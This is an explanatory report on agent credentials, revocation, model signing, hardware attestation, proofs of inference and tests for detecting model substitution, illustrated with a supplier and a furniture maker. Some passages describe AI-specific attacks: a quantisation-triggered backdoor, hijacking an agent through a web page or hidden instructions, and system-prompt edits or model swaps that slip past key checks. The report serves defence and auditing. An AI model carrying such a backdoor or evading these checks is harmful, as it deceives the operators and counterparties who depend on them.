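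If the supplier checks only the expiry time, the thief has the whole of *L*. With invented figures of 60 minutes for the lifetime, 20 minutes to notice and 5 minutes to spread the news, the results are:

| Situation | Longest time the thief can use the token |
|---|---|
| The supplier checks status on every request | 20 + 5 = 25 minutes |
| The supplier checks status but reuses answers for 10 minutes | 20 + 5 + 10 = 35 minutes |
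| The supplier checks only expiry | 60 minutes |
| The supplier checks only expiry, but tokens last 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The thief also has a 24-hour delegated token that nobody cancels | 24 hours |

A thief has less time to use a ten-minute token with no status checks than a one-hour token with constant checks. This is a good argument for the very short lifetimes that the OpenID Foundation group recommends, as long as the thief can't renew the token. The advantage grows if the furniture maker takes longer to notice the theft. If it took a day, a one-hour token would expire long before status checks could help.

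The last row of the table needs more explanation. Suppose the purchasing agent receives its token and immediately exchanges it for a second one that lets a helper place orders for 24 hours. The thief then copies both. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard that defines such exchanges, does not tightly link the new token to the old one. The old token's expiry time may influence the new one's, but the standard doesn't require this. Whether cancelling the first token also cancels the second depends on the system.

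If the furniture maker revokes only the first token after 20 minutes, the helper's token remains valid for another 23 hours and 40 minutes. Checking its status doesn't help the supplier, because nobody has revoked it and the authorisation server will correctly report it as active.

*Cascading revocation* means cancelling a credential together with everything derived from it. The revocation standard partly provides for this. A server that cancels a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same authorisation, if it can cancel access tokens. When a server cancels an access token, its policy determines whether it also cancels the refresh token.

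To cancel a whole chain, someone must know which token came from which. The OpenID Foundation group wants systems to log every exchange, recording who received the new token, what it permits and how long it lasts. One company can probably do this for its own agents. But if the helper exchanges its token again at a freight company's server, the furniture maker may not know the new token exists.

Ganesan's rule that a helper's mandate can't outlast the original avoids much of this difficulty. If issuers applied the same rule to tokens, the helper's token would expire by minute 60, even if nobody remembered to revoke it. An issuer can enforce the rule by checking the token it receives, whereas cascading revocation requires every issuer in the chain to keep records and pass on messages. The lifetime limit is therefore likely to be more dependable across companies, although it can't stop a theft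 within the first hour.

### Three exposures of credentials

Public incidents suggest that 20 minutes is an optimistic estimate of how long a theft goes unnoticed. Salesloft sells an AI chat agent called Drift, which customers connect to services such as Salesforce using OAuth tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that a thief used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

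The first round of revocation was too narrow. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens and switched off the connection. The Salesforce tokens had worked for 12 days after their first known misuse, and the email tokens for 19.

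A status check would not have exposed the thief in those weeks, because the tokens were still valid. The thief also searched the exported data for other credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys and passwords. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable those credentials, and the investigators told customers to find and replace them.

Six days after the Drift revocation, malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, began collecting credentials from developers' computers and publishing them in public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 2,349 distinct credentials in 1,079 repositories and treated each repository as one compromised system. The most common types included keys for GitHub, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI. A third of the compromised systems had at least one AI client installed.

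GitHub removed most of the repositories quickly, but Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* concludes that there was enough time to copy the files first. Removing the repositories didn't revoke the credentials in them. About half still worked when GitGuardian analysed them, and GitGuardian thought the owners were probably unaware of the leak. On 28 August, the attackers used GitHub tokens that were still valid to make 10,767 private repositories public. These contained another 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168 were valid.

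Drift's Salesforce tokens all belonged to one application, so two companies could cancel them in a single operation once they knew of the theft. The Nx credentials, by contrast, came from many services and belonged to many people. GitGuardian could warn the owners, but they had to cancel each credential with the service that issued it.

The third case involved credentials made for AI agents on Moltbook, a social network where agents post messages. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz told Moltbook's operators that a misconfigured database was exposing the tokens of 1.5 million registered agents. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the operators closed the gaps in just over three hours. Its timeline lists repairs to the database but no replacement of the tokens. Wiz doesn't report any theft, but if someone had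 copied tokens before the repairs, fixing the database would not have disabled them.

Attackers have since begun to automate this kind of theft. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published in November, reports that attackers used AI agents to search GitHub for leaked OAuth application secrets and act inside the affected organisations. An application secret lets its holder log in as the application and request tokens, so short token lifetimes give little protection until someone replaces the secret. GitGuardian had already estimated that two to four hours passed between theft and misuse in the Nx case. Companies that rely on someone to read a warning email and replace keys by hand are unlikely to respond that quickly.

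### Keys that a thief can't copy

In all three cases, the credentials could be used from another machine. Proof of possession makes a copied token useless without the private key, and if the key is in secure hardware that never releases it, malware can't copy the key either. In the earlier example, a thief who had copied only the token would then have no time to use it.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator combines the two. He expects it would have blocked the Nx theft because the malware would have found no usable credentials in files. He bases this judgement on incident reports, not on a test.

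The design also makes services less dependent on outside reports when deciding to revoke a key. Each service keeps its own record of an agent's public key and can cancel that key without affecting the person's account. Every signature includes a counter that must increase. If a service received signature 212 after signature 215, the agent's key might exist in two places, and the service would revoke it. The service would also revoke the key if the agent's mandate expired, the machine's software failed a check, or the record of the agent's actions had a gap.

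When a company's login system cancels the agent's access, a shared signal triggers the program holding the agent's keys to destroy them. The agent then can't sign new requests, even to services that haven't been notified of the revocation. This works better than waiting for every service to check a revocation list, at least where services require signatures.

Secure hardware can stop an intruder from copying a key, but not from using it. An intruder on the furniture maker's server could have the hardware sign false orders. The program that controls the key is supposed to refuse requests from software it didn't start. On most desktop systems, however, the hardware can't tell which process sent a request, so the restriction depends on ordinary software that an intruder with administrator rights can defeat. The supplier would then accept the false orders because their signatures were valid,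 and how long the intruder could keep placing them would again depend on how quickly someone noticed.

Ganesan would require a person to approve risky actions on a separate device. An intruder on the server couldn't give that approval alone, but the safeguard fails if the person approves requests without reading them. He has not yet built the full design, measured its performance, or formally proved its security. Secure hardware and signed tokens already exist separately, but it is unknown whether services would adopt the whole design.

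### What remains after revocation

Revocation applies only to future requests. If the supplier has already cut and shipped the hinges, cancelling the token won't bring them back, and the Drift thief still has the exported data. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe their revocation standard mainly as a way to clean up after a user logs out or removes an application, and state that it isn't intended as a general defence against token theft.

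The cause of the theft may also remain after the credential is revoked. In August 2026, malware stole login sessions from Claude users. Anthropic signed the affected accounts out everywhere and revoked the stolen tokens, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning*. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* adds that Anthropic told users these steps did not remove the malware. If someone logged in again on an infected computer, the malware could steal the new session.

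Revocation also cannot detect a manipulated agent. If a web page hijacks a purchasing agent, the agent still has its key, and every status check shows its token as active. Someone has to notice a problem in the orders before a quick way to cancel the token is useful.

Finally, cancelling an agent's credentials doesn't stop a model from running. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can cut off a customer's agent by cancelling the customer's access. But anyone with suitable computers and a copy of an open-weight model, such as the furniture maker's, can run it without permission. A thief who copied a private model's weights could do the same. Revoking the original agent's key would stop the thief from using that key, but the thief could run the copy under another name and get new credentials for it.

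### Blocking a fingerprint instead

If a model is copied, the supplier cannot revoke its fingerprint. Revocation depends on an issuer that keeps records of which credentials are valid, and a fingerprint has no issuer. Changing a record cannot remove the fingerprint from copies that are already running.

The supplier can instead put the fingerprint on a *blocklist*, a list of models whose agents it refuses to deal with. Nobody else has to follow the list, and blocking a model does not stop it from running.

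A blocklist also affects every agent on the same model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 agents place orders with the supplier, 2,000 of them run the furniture maker's model, and three of those 2,000 are fraudulent. If the supplier revokes its own approval of the three agents' keys, it stops only those three. If it blocks the model, it also stops 1,997 honest agents, including all forty of the furniture maker's. These figures assume a perfect fingerprint, whereas a real test would also block some agents running other models and miss some it should have caught. Blocking a fingerprint specific to one pairing of model and harness would affect fewer agents, but still every customer using that product.

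Recovery is also slower when the supplier blocks a model than when a key is stolen. After a theft, the furniture maker can generate a new key, register it with the supplier and resume ordering, perhaps on the same day. If its model is blocked, it has to persuade the supplier to make an exception, or switch to another model and retest its purchasing agent. The exception would probably rest on an issued credential, since the fingerprint can't distinguish the furniture maker from the fraudsters.

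Blocking a whole model makes sense when the fault is in the model. If researchers found a hidden trigger in its weights that made agents approve false invoices, every agent running those weights would be a risk, however carefully its owner had protected the keys. Revoking credentials would be clumsy in this case, because thousands of unconnected issuers would have to find and cancel the right ones.

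## Weight hashes and hardware attestation

The supplier can block a faulty model only if it can tell which agents run that model, and the agents' certificates don't show this. The most exact way to identify a model is to hash its files, and anyone with the files can do this on an ordinary computer. But the supplier never sees the files on the furniture maker's server.

### Signing a model's files

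A large model is usually stored as a folder of files. Several contain the weights, and others contain the model's configuration and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units the model processes. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, a signing program hashes every file and writes a *manifest*, a list of each file's path and hash. The program then signs the manifest, so a single signature covers the whole folder.

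*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for such signatures. The signature is a separate file, so developers don't have to repackage the model. They can sign with an ordinary certificate, a bare key, or Sigstore, an open-source signing system.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the last option. The training software proves its workload identity, or the developer's identity, to Sigstore's certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore stores the signature and certificate in a log, and the developer publishes proof of the log entry with the model. Users can check the signature even after the certificate expires. The company can also watch the log for signatures it didn't approve, such as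 one from a rogue employee.

When the furniture maker's engineers download the model, their software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. If both checks pass, the engineers have exactly the files that the signer approved. This doesn't show that the model is safe or that the signer trained it, since anyone can sign a copy of someone else's files. It also doesn't show which files a server later loads. Sharif (2026) points out in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* that Sigstore protects stored files but doesn't cover the outputs of a running model.

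### Why small changes break the match

A hash comparison shows only whether two files are identical, not how similar they are. Fine-tuning breaks the match even if the model's answers barely change. So does *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Converting the files to another format can break the match even when every weight keeps its value, because the hash is computed from the bytes in the file, not the numbers they represent. If the supplier's software reports a mismatch, the furniture maker may have repackaged the approved model or installed an unrelated one.

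Sharif proposed a partial remedy in a draft he submitted to the IETF in March 2026, which expired in October. His scheme hashes the weight arrays in a fixed order instead of the files, which should make the result less sensitive to how the weights are packaged. For very large models, it hashes each layer separately and combines the results into one value.

Quantisation still changes that value, so Sharif adds a signed record that links the quantised model to its source. The record contains both hashes and, for each layer, the largest and average errors that the conversion introduced. A supplier could accept the quantised model if it trusted whoever signed the record and the errors were within agreed limits.

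But small numerical errors don't guarantee similar behaviour. Sharif cites research on models that appeared harmless at full precision but behaved maliciously once quantised. The attack succeeded 88.7% of the time, and the models passed standard security checks. A supplier that approved the full-precision model after a safety test therefore has good reason to treat the quantised version as untested.

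### Credentials that outlast their model

A credential alone has the opposite weakness, because it can stay valid after the model changes. If an engineer fine-tunes or replaces a model stored outside the agent's container, the agent's software can renew its certificate as usual. Nobody has an obvious reason to revoke the certificate, since nothing was stolen or forged. The supplier's records still show one customer with an unbroken history, although a different model now makes the decisions.

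Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested attacks on a simulated network of eight organisations whose agents handle student records. In one attack, they replaced the model behind a registrar's agent with GPT-3.5-Turbo, running 75 trials with different original models and request wordings. Checks on the agents' keys and certificates stopped none of these substitutions, though the certificate check stopped every attempt to use a certificate from an unrecognised authority. The replacement model did the registrar's work, so its behaviour didn't reveal the substitution either.

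In another attack, the researchers added a malicious instruction to an agent's system prompt. With no extra defence, 27% of these attempts failed, all because the model refused. Key and certificate checks couldn't have stopped any more of them, since the edit didn't change the agent's credentials.

### Putting the hash in the agent's identity

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), which Otsuka and colleagues reviewed, ties an agent's identity to its model by putting a hash in the DID document or in a verifiable credential. The hash covers both the model and the software version, so updating either one requires a new record.

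Sharif proposes tying the hash to a signing key. When a company deploys a model, it signs a record linking the model's weight hash to a new key, and that key then signs every output along with a hash of the request. If the furniture maker later disputed an order, the supplier could show which request and declared model the output belonged to. The supplier would still be relying on the company's statement that the key belonged to that model.

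Handling updates is the main burden of these schemes. Suppose the furniture maker fine-tunes its model every month and trades with 200 suppliers, each of which approves models by their hashes. Each year, the maker needs 12 new identity records and the suppliers must make a total of 2,400 approval decisions. Publishing a record is cheap, even on a blockchain, but repeating the tests behind the first approval is not. If the suppliers skip the tests and approve every hash the maker sends, the hashes still record each change but no longer restrict what the maker can install.

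Bengio and colleagues want developers to signal only material changes, such as fine-tuning. This could spare suppliers a decision after each minor edit. But someone has to judge which changes are material, because a trivial edit changes the hash as completely as a major one.

An agent can also keep its identifier when its credential is reissued. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the identifier is a hash of the agent's public key. A separate token from the organisation's certificate authority can list the approved model and tools, along with a hash of the system prompt. The furniture maker could update the token and keep the identifier, so the supplier would recognise the same customer with a new model.

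Someone also has to check that the agent actually runs the recorded model. AgentDID (Xu et al.) has the issuer run a detection test on the model that the agent claims to use, and accept the claim only if the test succeeds. This is better than taking the operator's word, but the operator could replace the model after the test.

The supplier can't verify which model the agent is running by asking it for its weight hash. The hash of an open-weight model is public, so software running a different model could send the approved value. The supplier needs evidence of what the server has loaded, from a source that the server's operator can't easily tamper with.

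### How remote attestation works

*Remote attestation* gives an outsider a signed report on the software on a machine they can't inspect. The signing key stays inside secure hardware, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) or a *trusted execution environment* (TEE). A TPM records what a computer loads as it starts. A TEE also isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that other software on the machine can't read or alter it.

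If the furniture maker's agent ran on such a machine, the supplier could check it as follows:

1. The machine hashes each component before running it. A TPM adds each hash to a register using the rule *new value* = H(*old value*, *hash of the component*), where H is a hash function. The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. To cover the model, the software must also hash the weights and add the result.
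2. The supplier's verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, called a *nonce*.
3. The hardware signs the measurement together with the nonce. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the report as σ = Sign(Hash(*code*), *nonce*), using the key protected by the hardware.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the measurement with its *reference values*, the list of approved measurements.
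5. If all of these checks succeed, the supplier lets the agent open an ordering session. The same result could also trigger the release of a key. The owner of a private model, for example, could withhold the key that decrypts the weights until an approved machine had passed.

The verifier can be a separate organisation. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) treats this separation as the main advantage over an agent's own logs. The software that carries out an agent's actions usually also writes the log, so if someone has altered that software, it can produce a false log with a valid signature.

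Sokolov also warns that some deployments leave the model out of the measurement. An attestation report could therefore show that the furniture maker's server started the right operating system and agent program, even though someone had replaced the weights on an unmeasured disk.

*EnclaveX* (2026) measured 1.18 seconds for a full check on a system that combines an Intel protected virtual machine with an Nvidia H200 GPU. The system's own additions added only about 1.3% to the time taken by the hardware's normal attestation. A one-second delay would hardly matter at the start of an ordering session, but it would be a nuisance before every click.

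### Connecting an agent's actions to its model

Attesting the machine at the start of a session doesn't show what the agent did afterwards. Sokolov therefore ran a small experiment that bound an attestation report to a record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. His software hashed the outcome together with a fresh nonce, and the TPM included this hash in the data it signed. Changing the recorded outcome later would make the record inconsistent with the report.

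He tried four cases:

| What the verifier received | Result |
|---|---|
| A new report from the approved state | Accepted as "attested" |
| A valid report with a different model measurement | Marked "contested" |
| An old report in reply to a new nonce | Marked "expired" |
| A genuine report with a forged outcome | Rejected |

Hardware attestation is most useful to the supplier when an order is disputed. The order might appear properly authorised in the agent's log even though the hardware's measurement shows that the approved model wasn't loaded.

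The experiment shows that the parts can work together, but it provides no hardware protection because Sokolov used a software TPM emulator on one workstation. He also made up the action record and used a stand-in value for the measurement in the model's register instead of hashing a model file. His simplified verifier didn't check a manufacturer's certificates. He says the next step is a study with real hardware and a real model measurement.

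Even with a real TPM, the attestation report would connect the recorded outcome to a measured machine without establishing that the model would give the same answer again. Models often choose their words partly at random, so nobody can confirm the outcome just by rerunning the model.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system, built on real hardware, that runs an agent's control software in a protected Intel virtual machine and its model on an Nvidia H100 GPU with similar protection. The system is designed for regulators who want to observe an agent without receiving its weights.

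KNOX converts the user's request into a list of tool calls and system calls that the agent may make. A monitor compares each action with the list and allows or blocks it. The system records the decision in a form that several regulators can verify independently. The attestations include a hash of the model's weights, so a regulator can connect the recorded behaviour to a particular model. Attestation added less than 1% overhead. A supplier could use such evidence, but only if the furniture maker agreed to run its agent in this kind of system.

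Nguyen and Husain also tested a check on the agent's configuration. With this check, the system stopped 100% of model replacements (up from 0%), altered tools (up from 81%), and altered system prompts (up from 27%).

These results are better evidence of what key and certificate checks miss than of how well attestation would work against a dishonest operator. The check compares the running setup with an approved one, so it always catches a mismatch if the reported values are accurate. In the simulation, the check ran in the same process as the agent, without secure hardware, so an intruder who controlled the machine could have supplied false values. The researchers also could not have hashed every model's weights, because some models, such as GPT-4o-mini, are closed services.

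The simulation also had organisations check their own agents, whereas the supplier needs to check someone else's. Nguyen and Husain's released software does allow this. Each request includes a signed report of the caller's current model, tools and prompt, and the receiver compares it with the approved configuration in the caller's token. But the experimental results don't come from that software, and the check still depends on the caller's machine reporting accurately.

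The simulated checks took about 174 microseconds per request in total. The simulation left out hardware attestation, so this figure is of little use for estimating the overhead of attestation.

### Proofs of inference

A *zero-knowledge proof of inference* uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware to show which weights produced a response. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then sends a response with a proof that anyone can check against the commitment. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve.

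Proving an inference has quickly become faster, but it still takes much longer than running the model normally. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 110 tokens (word fragments) per second for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, on a single H100 GPU. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, is more specific about the baseline, reporting that proving takes 71 to 93 times as much time per GPU as a normal server needs to process the prompt.

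*Sable* (2026) adds that FlashProve worked with a context of 1,024 tokens, which is short for an agent that reads web pages. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) present a system they designed for agents. It proved a complete run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds. At these speeds, the supplier could ask for a proof of an unusually large order but probably not of every page the agent opened.

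Song objects that FlashProve's proof covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while the server runs a floating-point version that can give different results. His alternative checks random samples of the computation the server actually performed, but its default settings let a provider skip just under half of the work undetected.

A valid proof can also be attached to the wrong job. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers. A generic proof stayed valid after the researchers changed six kinds of details about the service, such as which request the proof belonged to. Their system binds these details to the proof, and it rejected every change. Producing a complete proof took 50 to 206 seconds for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and checking one took 2 to 5 seconds, so they recommend the system for later audits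 and payments.

Song notes that his proof doesn't show which GPU did the work. Even a perfect proof identifies the model but not its user, so the supplier would still need an issued credential to find out who is paying.

### What the supplier still has to trust

Hardware attestation needs a trustworthy manufacturer. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys or found a serious flaw in its chips could produce false reports that passed every check. Duddu and He's threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. KNOX excludes attacks by people with physical access to the machine. The KNOX exclusion matters if the furniture maker keeps the server in its own building, because the supplier wants to check the furniture maker's honesty. Keeping the server at an independent cloud company reduces that problem, but then the supplier also depends on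 the cloud company's staff.

The list of approved values matters as much as the hardware. If the furniture maker writes the list, a successful check shows only that the maker is running the model it declared. If the supplier requires a model that passed a safety test, the tester has to publish a hash of the exact files it tested, and the supplier has to trust the tester. The list also needs regular maintenance. The supplier will turn away honest customers who have installed a security update if the new version is missing from the list, and will admit agents with known faults if old versions are never removed.

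Anything outside the measurement can change without detection. A report that covers only the weights doesn't reveal an altered prompt or a malicious tool. Operators can measure these too, as Nguyen and Husain's design does, but each legitimate edit to the prompt then requires a new approved value. No operator can approve every web page before an agent reads it. In the simulation, the system stopped about half of the attacks that hid instructions in data, and adding the configuration check made no difference.

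Finally, the furniture maker may not have the weights. If its agent calls a hosted model, attesting the maker's own server shows which program made the call but not which model answered. The hosting company would have to supply the attestation or the proof. Anthropic has described how it might run its models in protected hardware to secure their weights and its users' data, but it called the work an early sketch and did not commit to offering it as a feature. Customers of a service that provides neither an attestation nor a proof have to judge the model from its answers.

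## Testing whether a service runs the model it claims

If the furniture maker pays a hosting company to run its open-weight model, the host could save money by running a smaller model or a heavily compressed copy instead, and the purchasing agent's certificate would still be valid. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term *model substitution* for a provider covertly running a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. Even a provider with harmless motives can hurt its customers this way, because any tests they ran on the advertised model no longer apply.

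Even without access to the weights or a hardware proof, the furniture maker can send the service as many questions as it likes and compare the answers with those from a trusted copy of the claimed model.

For an open-weight model, the furniture maker can get a reference by renting suitable hardware for a few hours and running the developer's signed files. For a closed model, the only reference is usually the developer's own service, which is enough to check a reseller but not the developer. A customer who doubts the developer can compare the service's current answers with saved ones. This may show that the service has changed, but not whether it ran the right model originally.

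### Comparing two sets of answers

A model's wording varies randomly, so two different answers to the same question don't show that they came from different models. Researchers therefore compare many answers with a *two-sample test*. The furniture maker would send the same questions repeatedly to the service and to the reference, then calculate how far apart the two sets of answers are. Even two sets from the same model would differ somewhat, just as two handfuls of sweets from one jar rarely contain the same mix of colours. The test checks whether the distance is larger than chance would produce.

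The furniture maker can pool the answers from the service and the reference, split them at random into two new sets, and measure the distance again. Repeating this a thousand times shows what distances chance alone produces. If the service and the reference run the same model with the same settings, the original distance should be typical of these shuffled distances. The test flags the service if the original distance exceeds 95% of them, which keeps the false mismatch rate at about 5% for a service that behaves exactly like the reference.

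Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test of this kind for ordinary text. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. The researchers average this similarity over pairs of reference answers, pairs of service answers and mixed pairs. The distance is then

(reference pairs) + (service pairs) − 2 × (mixed pairs).

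For example, if the averages were 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25, the distance would be 0.10. It would be zero if the mixed pairs also averaged 0.30.

The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, it caught compressed and watermarked copies a median of 77.4% of the time, but it often missed copies that stored the weights at half precision. The test was better at detecting when one model had been completely replaced with another. Among 13 models, it caught every swap every time, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, which it caught about three times in four.

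In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one of four Llama models offered by one of nine companies. Because running a model at half precision is common and fairly harmless, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both the full-precision and the half-precision reference. They flagged 11 of the 31, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. An audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test.

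None of the 11 failures proves that a service substituted another model, because compression, a watermark or a wrongly implemented sampling setting could also cause a failure. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which suggests a different model. But its answers also varied less than the reference's, and a sampling setting can have that effect on the right model. The furniture maker could reasonably ask a flagged company for an explanation, but this evidence wouldn't justify accusing the company of fraud.

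### Unofficial resellers

Unofficial resellers of closed models probably have a stronger incentive to cheat. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such resellers used in the code of 187 research papers. Most were run by anonymous individuals. The researchers audited three popular resellers, testing eight models at each. They used LLMmap, which sends a model probing questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models.

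Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a model other than the advertised one. This figure covers only three of the 17 resellers. On endpoints the researchers set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of those running the advertised model and missed 5% of those running a different one. At that false-positive rate, 24 endpoints running the advertised models would produce fewer than one false mismatch on average. A second check, model equality testing, found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

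The audit is good evidence that many of the resellers' endpoints differed from the official ones, but weaker evidence of which models they were running. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet they scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, a much smaller gap than Zhang and colleagues would expect from such a small model. Perhaps the real model was missing from the database and GLM-4-9B was only the nearest entry, which is the open-set problem again. Four other mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, a swap that a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make.

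### False alarms from system prompts

A hosting company can run the right model and still fail a test based on the text of the model's answers. Many companies add their own system prompt to the customer's input, perhaps telling the model to be helpful or to follow a safety policy. The prompt changes the wording of the answers without changing the model's weights.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, looked for signs that services were not running the models they claimed on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies. They compared the number of input tokens each service reported with their own counts. The reported numbers did not match the model's official format at 44% of 75 endpoints. Nine endpoints consistently reported more tokens than the researchers had sent.

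Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, have the model pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often the service and the reference choose each option. With five such questions and 250 requests, their test had high detection rates across 240 ordered pairs of models, at an estimated 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. Even with such simple answers, though, changing the settings made the test flag some models that nobody had replaced. They point out that such a test can't distinguish a new model from an added search tool or any other change in the service.

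Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose AgentProv, a method that checks which tools a model chooses rather than what text it writes. Developers now train models specifically to use tools, and different models come to prefer different tools for the same job. A system prompt may change how a model phrases a reply, but it is less likely to change which of four calendar tools the model picks. The method also works with services that return only a tool call.

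The auditor writes a set of *templates*, each with a request and several equivalent tools. For example, the request may be to schedule a team meeting, with tools that include `create_event`, `schedule_meeting` and `add_event`, all with the same description. The auditor sends each template to the reference and the service 50 times, shuffling the tools so that a tendency to pick the first one doesn't favor any particular tool. The auditor counts answers with no tool call and answers with a garbled one as separate categories.

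Suppose that one template gave these results (the figures are invented, and the example leaves out the extra categories):

| Tool | Reference | Service | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create_event` | 60% | 40% | 0.20² = 0.04 |
| `schedule_meeting` | 30% | 40% | 0.10² = 0.01 |
| `add_event` | 10% | 20% | 0.10² = 0.01 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.06 |

The squared distance for this template is 0.06. If the service were running the reference model, the squared distance between two samples of 50 would be about 2 × (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²) / 50 ≈ 0.02 on average. A squared distance as large as 0.06 would arise by chance roughly one time in ten, so this template alone would not be enough to flag the service.

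A full audit therefore uses 20 templates. AgentProv calculates each share over all the answers in the audit, which makes every share 20 times smaller and turns this template's 0.06 into 0.06 / 20² = 0.00015. It then adds up the 20 contributions. To find the threshold, it shuffles the labels "reference" and "service" within each template 1,000 times, recalculating the total each time. It flags the service if the real total exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. The division by 20² doesn't affect the decision because it shrinks the real and shuffled totals by the same factor.

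The researchers compared each of 36 open-weight models with itself and with every other model. AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and accepted all 36 matches. This shows that the method works, but not that it is better than its rivals, since model equality testing achieved the same results. RUT, another text-based test, scores the service's words by how highly the reference model ranks them. It also distinguished all 630 pairs, but wrongly flagged two of the 36 matches.

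AgentProv's advantage appeared when the researchers kept the weights fixed and changed only the system prompt. Any flag was then a false mismatch:

| System prompt added | Model equality testing | RUT | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| One short sentence | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| About 50 tokens of customer-service instructions | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
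| A safety policy | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Instructions from an agent framework | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

In the main experiment (the first three rows), AgentProv raised 1 false alarm in 15 tests, model equality testing raised 10, and RUT raised 8. The difference is large, but the 15 tests used only five models, all with under two billion parameters. Even if the tests were independent, one alarm in 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 32%. The last row is also a warning for anyone auditing agents, because an agent's harness usually adds instructions of this kind.

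Nobody outside the hosting company knows which model a live service actually runs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested nine OpenRouter endpoints. AgentProv accepted seven as running the claimed model, RUT accepted two and model equality testing accepted one. Five of the nine showed signs of a hidden prompt, and AgentProv accepted four of those five, which is consistent with hidden prompts affecting the results of the text-based tests. However, in three of the five cases the sign was a single extra token, and AgentProv may also have missed real changes to the models. In a separate check on two models compressed to 4 bits per weight, the text-based tests detected the change in both, while AgentProv detected it in only one.

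### Auditing the model inside a coding agent

The furniture maker's engineers might also use a coding agent, whose harness runs on their own computers while the model runs on a remote service. The harness adds long instructions and sends the result of every command back to the model, so fingerprints designed for plain questions and answers may not work here. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, a method that instead uses patterns in how the agent works.

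LIDAR gives the agent three small programming jobs, each in two versions. In the first, the agent fixes a bug, and the researchers record whether it tests its repair unprompted. In the second, a test run fails in one version because of a temporary error, and the agent must decide whether to retry or investigate. In the third, one version contains a test that contradicts the written instructions. Two agents can produce the same correct code and still differ in which files they read, when they run tests and how they report the result.

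The six runs make one fingerprint of 272 measurements. The software compares it with stored fingerprints of known models, allowing for each measurement's normal variation between runs. The engineers take all the measurements on their own machine, so the remote service can't falsify them, though it can influence what the agent does.

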